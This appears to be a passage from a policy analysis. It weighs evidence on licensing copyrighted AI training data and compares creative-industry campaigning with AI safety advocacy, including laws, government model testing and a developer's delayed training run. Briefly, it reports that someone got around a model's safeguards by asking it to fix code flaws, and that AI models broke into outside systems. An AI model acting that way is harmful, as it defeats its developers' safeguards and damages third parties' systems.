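The evidence that licensing rules would weaken models comes mainly from the Swiss Apertus project. Its researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters twice, once with all the training material and once without the material that lacked a suitable licence. Removing that material lowered the score on a reasoning version of the MMLU exam from 51 to 25 percent, but caused almost no loss on simpler tasks. Under a licensing rule, a developer could pay for some of the material that the experiment removed. Thelle and colleagues also report that 5 trillion carefully chosen tokens can train a better model than 30 trillion noisy ones, which weakens the argument that developers need all the available data.

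*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates that an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035, and that the opt-out rule would keep €942 billion of that gain. It also estimates that the opt-out rule would add €942 billion more than a rule requiring permission, which implies that a permission rule would leave no gain at all. That is hard to believe when developers are already signing licences and Europeans can use models trained elsewhere.

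### Whether free use reduces the supply of new work

If competition from AI discourages creators, as Judge Chhabria feared, future models would have less new material to learn from.

The best evidence about training comes from stock photo sites, and Peukert reviews four studies of them. Lin found that uploads fell 21 percent on a site that trained on its contributors' pictures, while uploads to a comparison site stayed level. On Unsplash, uploads fell by about 20 percent after the site released images for commercial AI use, and the new pictures were less varied and less novel. Huang and colleagues found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI but rose on a competitor that banned it, so some of the loss may be due to contributors switching sites. The fourth study, by Goldberg and Lam, measured the effect of a site admitting AI-made images, which reflects competition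 from AI outputs rather than contributors' reaction to training.

Four studies of photographers cannot show how novelists or reporters would respond, and they do not show that payment would reverse the fall. Some historical evidence suggests that it could. After Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. But extending protection for existing works has mostly raised prices without leading to more new work. By the same logic, the Bartz settlement does little to fund new books, because it compensates authors for past piracy.

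AI search is the more immediate danger for news publishers. In a randomised field experiment summarised in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google's AI-written answers cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent and did not make users more satisfied. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found that the answers reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, but did not estimate whether anyone wrote less as a result. An early study that Peukert cites found that overall traffic to American news sites held steady after Google introduced the feature, so the effect probably varies by type of site.

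A licence for training would not bring those readers back, because the answers draw on pages that the search engine retrieves. ITIF, an American technology think tank, opposes broad compulsory licensing for training but supports targeted remedies where outputs cause proven harm (*Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, 2026). The evidence on search fits this distinction between training and outputs better than the evidence on photographs does.

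### What economic models predict

Peukert compares four rules in a model where the value of AI depends on both existing and new work:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

Here A is how much users value AI, D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of those works that developers can use. μ is the flow of new work relative to the flow needed to keep the stock up to date, and cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and m determine how much missing and outdated material matters.

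Suppose creators produce 20 percent less than the model needs. If m is 0.5, A falls by about 11 percent. Total welfare, the combined benefit to users, companies and creators, rises with the square of A, so it falls by 20 percent. If m is only 0.1, welfare falls by about 4 percent. Peukert acknowledges that m is hard to measure and expects it to be higher for news than for literature. It may also be low for mathematics and programming, where developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers.

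| Rule | Total welfare per year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | Full access, and a royalty just high enough to sustain new work |
| Negotiated licences | $84.6 billion | Gaps in the data and higher prices for users |
| Free use | $79.8 billion | Full access but less new work |
| Free use with an opt-out | $73.9 billion | Less new work and gaps in the data |

Peukert presents these figures as illustrations, not policy advice. The ranking depends on administrative costs and on competition among AI companies. If a collecting body wastes much of the money or AI companies face few rivals, the best royalty falls towards zero. The model also assumes that owners earn nothing by opting out. In practice, owners who refuse crawlers can sell access, as many news publishers do, so the model probably understates the value of the EU's current rule.

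The coalitions' resistance to statutory licences is reasonable from their members' point of view, even if such a licence would be better for society. Creators make a net $32.2 billion under negotiated licences but only about $3 million under a statutory licence, which pays them just enough to cover the cost of extra work. AI companies make $2.3 billion under the statutory licence and $1.3 billion under negotiated ones. Users gain most from the statutory licence, because they bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices.

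*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photo site, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on it. Suppose the weaker creator needs $100 a month to stay. If the platform pays nothing for training data, she has to earn that money from sales, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for hers to sell. Otherwise she would leave and take her data with her. Once she receives a share of AI revenue, the platform can raise the price of human work until nobody buys her pictures, and she stays on as a supplier of training data.

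In this model, both creators earn more when the platform has to pay, but consumers are worse off. This result holds only if creators can withdraw their data and the platform's AI could not earn money without it. Neither condition fits a frontier laboratory that copied a public website years ago and doesn't sell the owner's work, so the model applies better to Shutterstock than to OpenAI.

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both free use and strong individual rights. Free use pays creators nothing. Under individual rights, each creator faces a few powerful buyers who can pay less than the work is worth to society, so creators put in less effort. The buyers also want representative data, which lowers the price of the most original work the most. An experimental novelist would lose more than the author of a conventional thriller. Over time, people who rely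 on good AI tools produce more similar work, and later models trained on it get worse. This last prediction remains speculative, since frontier models have kept improving.

One proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to what their work contributes. This supports collective licensing, but it assumes that the intermediary knows what each work contributes and acts in its members' interests. Real collecting societies fall well short of that, and research that Peukert cites suggests that they pay little to artists other than the biggest stars.

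*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use benefits society while training data is plentiful but harms it when new human work is scarce. This helps to reconcile the two sides, because developers can be right about existing web content while creators are right about future journalism.

### Whether training moves abroad

Biga warns that strict rules would push companies to more permissive countries. No company appears to have moved an existing training programme because of copyright. Anthropic's plan to run its models in Queensland without training them there comes closest, but it is a decision not to start training.

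The other evidence is weaker. Thelle and colleagues report that major AI products arrived in Europe four months to more than a year late, but note that copyright rules were stable throughout. Peukert reports that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries with copyright exceptions that cover data analysis, but warns that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the law.

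Guinea blames data scarcity for Europe's AI investment gap with the United States. According to CEPA, private AI investment in 2024 was €101 billion in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. For generative AI alone, it was €27 billion and €1.3 billion. The proportionally larger gap in generative AI fits Guinea's explanation, because generative models use the most copyrighted text. But they also need the most computing power and capital, which the United States has in far greater supply, so the figures don't show whether Europe is held back more by a lack of data or by a lack of computing power and capital.

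A licensing rule gives companies a reason to move only if the fee depends on where they copy. A developer could avoid a tax on copying in France by training in Texas. Open Future's proposed levy would take a percentage of EU revenue wherever the company had trained its model, so moving would not reduce the payment. A company could avoid the levy by leaving the European market, but it would lose all its revenue from European customers. The risk of an exodus, which Atlantico's French opinion column *Loi Darcos et IA, vers l'exil des data centers* (2026) warns about, therefore depends on how legislators design the payment.

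Masnick takes the Justice Department's warning about foreign rivals to mean China, and calls that argument weak. If price were the only issue, the disadvantage to American developers would be small, since a company of OpenAI's size could afford to pay for the books. American limits on chip exports probably hurt Chinese developers much more than cheap data helps them. The warning would be stronger if many copyright owners refused to sell at any price, because American developers would then lose material that Chinese developers could keep using.

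### Open-weight and academic projects

A fixed licensing bill would hurt open-weight developers most, because they give their models away. A company such as Meta can cover the cost from other businesses, but a university or non-profit can't. Licences might also forbid releasing weights that can reproduce the licensed works. If these obstacles stopped American and European groups from publishing open models, users would probably turn to Chinese ones. The argument about rivalry with China is therefore more convincing for open models than for the leading commercial laboratories.

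Using only openly licensed text would avoid licensing fees, but there is too little of it to train a frontier model. Publicly funded groups in the EU have a copyright exception for research, but it is less clear what happens when a company builds a product on a model they release. In *New study*, the Polish digital policy organisation Centrum Cyfrowe predicts that copyright law will obstruct Europe's plans for open, public AI unless policymakers intervene.

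Two proposals would charge those who make money from a model and exempt researchers. Peukert suggests a levy on commercial products based on research. Under Open Future's plan, a university could train and release an open model without paying, but a cloud company that sold access to it in the EU would owe a share of the revenue. The same would apply to a Chinese open-weight model hosted in Europe. In return, copyright owners would lose the right to opt their publicly available work out of training, though they could still put it behind a paywall and license it separately. Open Future has not settled where to draw the line for open models, and it developed the plan in consultation with Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two developers that would have to pay.

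## Creative coalitions and safety advocacy compared

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. No frontier developer is known to have postponed a training run over copyright. Safety campaigners had wanted delays like this since 2023, but it is unclear how much credit they deserve, because many of the laboratories' own employees, and governments worried about hacking, were also pressing for caution.

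### The safety record

The table lists the main events and the likeliest cause of each.

| Event | What it changed for developers | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nothing visible | Advocacy, without result |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Nothing, because the governor vetoed it | Advocacy |
| Testing agreements, from 2024 | Officials examine some models before release | Advocacy at first, security concern by 2026 |
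| Safety chapter of the EU Code, July 2025 | Risk assessments and reports to a regulator | Legislators, with help from advocacy |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Advocacy |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Similar duties from January 2027 | Advocacy |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew two models for under three weeks | Government security concern |
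| Moonshot's data removal, October 2026 | A model with weaker hacking skills | Company choice |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A training run starts at least six weeks late | Company choice |

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. It asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said the next month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not credit it for this. Musk had already launched a competing laboratory, xAI, when BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a reply in July by technologists who rejected the doomsday predictions. Fortune (2023) quotes its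 view that the pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors".

SB 1047 would have affected training directly. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's political arm among its sponsors. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The state attorney general could have sued over disasters such as mass deaths. The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

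Wiener followed a year later with SB 53, which dropped the conditions on starting a training run. Developers that exceed a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in revenue must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Neither state would probably have legislated without advocacy, but in both cases campaigners gave up the provisions most likely to delay a model.

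The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice demands more of its signatories than the copyright chapter does. They promise to assess their most advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and to report the results to the AI Office. xAI signed the safety chapter but refused the copyright one. Before ChatGPT existed, safety groups had lobbied the EU to cover general-purpose models, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter. But most large laboratories had published their own safety plans by 2025, so it is hard to say how much the chapter changed.

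### Governments and security

In November 2023 Britain set up a body to test advanced models, and in August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaigning about catastrophic risk had helped put such testing on governments' agendas. The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

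The administration's interest grew after Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, lists the release of Mythos among the motives for the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asked agencies to design a voluntary process for testing models before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before its signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American firms competing with China. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and explicitly imposed no mandate. Politico, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the shorter period the industry's latest victory. The legal site Lawfare called the testing provision "conspicuously hands-off".

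Ten days later, on 12 June, the same administration's Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not separate those users from the rest, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought those flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The department lifted the controls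 on 30 June after a national security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Security concerns are the most likely cause of the order, whether or not they were justified. Political hostility may have contributed, since the administration and Anthropic were often at odds. There is no sign that safety campaigners asked for the order, and it does not much resemble the open, rule-based process that Anthropic said it wanted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the new testing framework voluntary in name only. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

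In September, after a series of safety failures in which AI models broke into outside systems, the White House turned to self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

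### Companies that held back

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent. Removing the material made sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out safeguards added later. Moonshot probably made this choice on its own, although it may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments.

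In September, before Anthropic delayed its pretraining, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing very rapidly since about the summer and that companies must slow down to let safety work catch up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to control its speed. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety incident prompted the decision.

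Pressure on Anthropic had been growing before it delayed training its latest model. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They said that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Watchdogs had been calling for a slowdown for years, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Still, the delay was Anthropic's own decision, and its rivals did not have to follow. The safety movement may have contributed more earlier, when its worries helped persuade Amodei and his colleagues to found the company.

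The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and pretraining is only one source of progress. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low, but even a week would be only a sixth of the delay.

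Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects a larger effect from this rule, forecasting that if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The forecasts use the same group's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

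Campaigners who want a halt were unimpressed. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### The five effects side by side

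| Effect | Copyright and creative campaigning | Safety advocacy and safety concerns | Larger effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access to data | Sites holding 5 to 7 percent of the text in three public corpora refused an AI crawler in 2024 | Some laboratories remove small amounts of hazardous material | Copyright |
| Cost | $1.5 billion settlement, licence fees, legal work | Testing, security and staff; small fines under state law | Copyright, on the figures available |
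| Disclosure | Training-data summaries, court records | Safety plans, incident reports, evaluators inside laboratories | Safety |
| Timing or size of training runs | No known case | One run delayed by at least six weeks | Safety |
| Which firms can compete | Fixed costs weigh on small firms; one start-up closed | State laws exempt smaller developers | Copyright |

**Data access.** Opt-outs cover far more text than safety filters do, though many come from software defaults rather than campaigns. A newspaper that refuses a crawler is not trying to make the model worse at anything, and a model trained without the refused text seems to lose very little. Moonshot did remove material to weaken its model, but the model kept most of its hacking ability.

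**Cost.** The Bartz settlement is the largest known cost that either creative coalitions or safety advocates have imposed on a developer. A developer would have to pay the maximum fine under California's safety law 1,500 times to match it. Laboratories may well spend more than that on security, testing and alignment research, but most of this spending is voluntary, and they do not report it in a form that outsiders can compare. Anthropic's delay could also cost it revenue if customers move to rivals. Investors did not seem worried, since its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news could have moved them.

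Safety evaluators have seen more of what happens inside AI laboratories than copyright owners have. According to ABC News, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Copyright owners usually have to sue to get that kind of access, though a lawsuit can force a defendant to hand over records. METR had access because Anthropic invited it in, so the evaluators' advantage depends partly on goodwill.

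The effects of creative coalitions and safety advocacy can both be measured in days of delay. If obeying every opt-out required about 5 percent more computing, a 90-day training run on the same chips would take four or five days longer. That estimate is hypothetical, since no developer is known to have obeyed every opt-out. Anthropic's actual delay was at least 42 days, but it involved a single run at a single company, and the forecasters expect it to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

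**Competition.** Individually negotiated licences favour companies with money and lawyers, and Thomson Reuters' lawsuit helped put Ross Intelligence out of business. Legislators have so far deliberately spared small firms from safety laws by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue. The export-control order hurt a leading laboratory's ability to compete, but for less than three weeks.

### Why the results differ

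Copyright owners could put pressure on developers under existing law. US federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. An author whose book is in a pirated dataset meets that test and can often claim statutory damages. Someone who fears that a future model will escape human control has no injury that a court can assess. California's SB 53 doesn't let that person sue over that risk, because it leaves enforcement to the state attorney general.

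That difference shrinks once AI causes harm that people can point to. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and a business hacked by an AI agent could presumably sue as well. Similarly, governments acted on hacking in 2026 when models became good at it, after years of mostly asking for voluntary promises about catastrophe.

Safety groups can raise large sums. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Donations pay for research, lobbying and advertising, but they cannot force a company to respond to a lawsuit. Copyright litigation can, and it can also fund itself through legal fees, such as the $101.6 million awarded to the lawyers in Bartz. Safety groups have also faced well-funded opponents. In 2025 backers including the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg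 Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

Both movements have famous supporters. Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024) reports that members of those bands signed a 2024 statement against unlicensed training, along with the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore. They were describing something that had happened to their own work, and developers do not deny copying on a vast scale. The safety movement's supporters include Nobel laureates and two of the most cited scientists alive, but they are making forecasts, which other experts publicly dispute.

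Newsom's decisions in September 2024 show how politicians respond to the two kinds of claim. He signed bills protecting performers against digital replicas, one of which SAG-AFTRA called the first of its kind in the country. On 28 September he signed AB 2013, the training-data disclosure law, and the next day he vetoed SB 1047. The harm to an actor whose voice a studio copies is easy to grasp, whereas the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent had not happened. The comparison is imperfect because the performers' bills cost AI developers almost nothing, while SB 1047 could have exposed them to huge legal claims.

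Public opinion does not explain the gap. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, only 5 percent of Americans supported unregulated AI development, The Daily Beast reported, and 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. In Britain, a 2024 YouGov poll for the campaign group Reset Tech found that about seven in ten people wanted AI companies to pay royalties for training material. Campaigners commissioned both surveys, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Support for AI rules also crosses party lines. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed the same statement on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute pointed out.

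Some politicians have nevertheless found creators easier to accommodate than safety advocates. The White House's legislative plan of March 2026 asked Congress for new laws on five subjects, according to NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026). These included the licensing of intellectual property but not the dangers of frontier models. A company can also meet a demand for payment on its own. A laboratory can buy a licence and remain competitive, but if it slows its training, it risks losing customers and staff to laboratories that don't.

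### Where the movements have worked together

Performers were SB 1047's most famous supporters, but the bill did not become law. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women sent Newsom letters in favour of it. More than 120 actors and producers followed with their own letter, including the director J.J. Abrams, the actor Mahershala Ali and the television producer Shonda Rhimes, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Government Technology reported that the letter thanked Newsom for the bills protecting artists and described SB 1047 as "about protecting everyone".

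The movements were on the same side again in 2025, when both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety wrote about it. The first signers included the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Fry had already complained that somebody cloned his voice from his audiobooks, and Gordon-Levitt had already argued in the Washington Post that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on.

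Farfan reported in the art magazine Hyperallergic that the artists' own 2024 statement had more than 25,000 signatures and condemned "the unlicensed use of creative works" as a threat to livelihoods. A developer could satisfy its signers by buying licences, but no payment would meet the demands of the superintelligence statement.

### Arguments over an alliance

In 2023, some organisers who want to restrict AI development argued that safety donors should help creators sue. They reasoned that new safety laws might take years, while copyright already existed and creators, journalists and data workers were already organising. This has proved only partly right. The lawsuits started quickly, exposed what laboratories had copied and made them pay far more than any safety law has, but they have not visibly slowed the development of a frontier model.

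The main objection is that licensing buys off the opposition without reducing the danger. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI over its reliance on fair use, wrote the 2024 statement and founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that promotes licensed training data. Publishers Weekly reported that he argued for licensing at a forum hosted by the Association of American Publishers and the Copyright Alliance. A developer could meet all his conditions and still build a model that finds security flaws for criminals, because that skill comes from code and practice on tasks, not from novels. Large copyright owners that sign licensing deals also gain a financial interest in the developers' success.

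Supporters of an alliance can answer that this objection is strongest for companies with catalogues. A record label can sell access and move on, but a session musician or an actor may still lose work to AI after the label has been paid. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is consistent with that distinction. Unions and individual artists are therefore more promising allies for safety groups than the trade bodies that represent large owners.

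Some people in the safety movement also dislike the idea because they think society should not give up useful technology to protect particular jobs. They worry that campaigners who back copyright claims only to slow AI down would be hiding their real motives, though campaigners could avoid this by saying openly that they support delay for different reasons from the creative industries. An alliance would also be awkward for groups close to Anthropic, which supports safety laws, defends training as fair use and has paid the largest copyright settlement in the industry.

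Distrust also runs the other way. Days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers known for criticizing large language models replied that it distracted from present harms, including "massive data theft". They argued that warnings about future superintelligence make the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. That argument is less convincing now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems, but the complaint that safety campaigners neglected creators was fair.

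Federal preemption will test how far creative coalitions and safety groups are willing to help each other. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the FRONTIER Act now before Congress would preempt almost no state laws except those on AI safety. Safety groups need allies against the bill, but the music industry has much less to lose from it.
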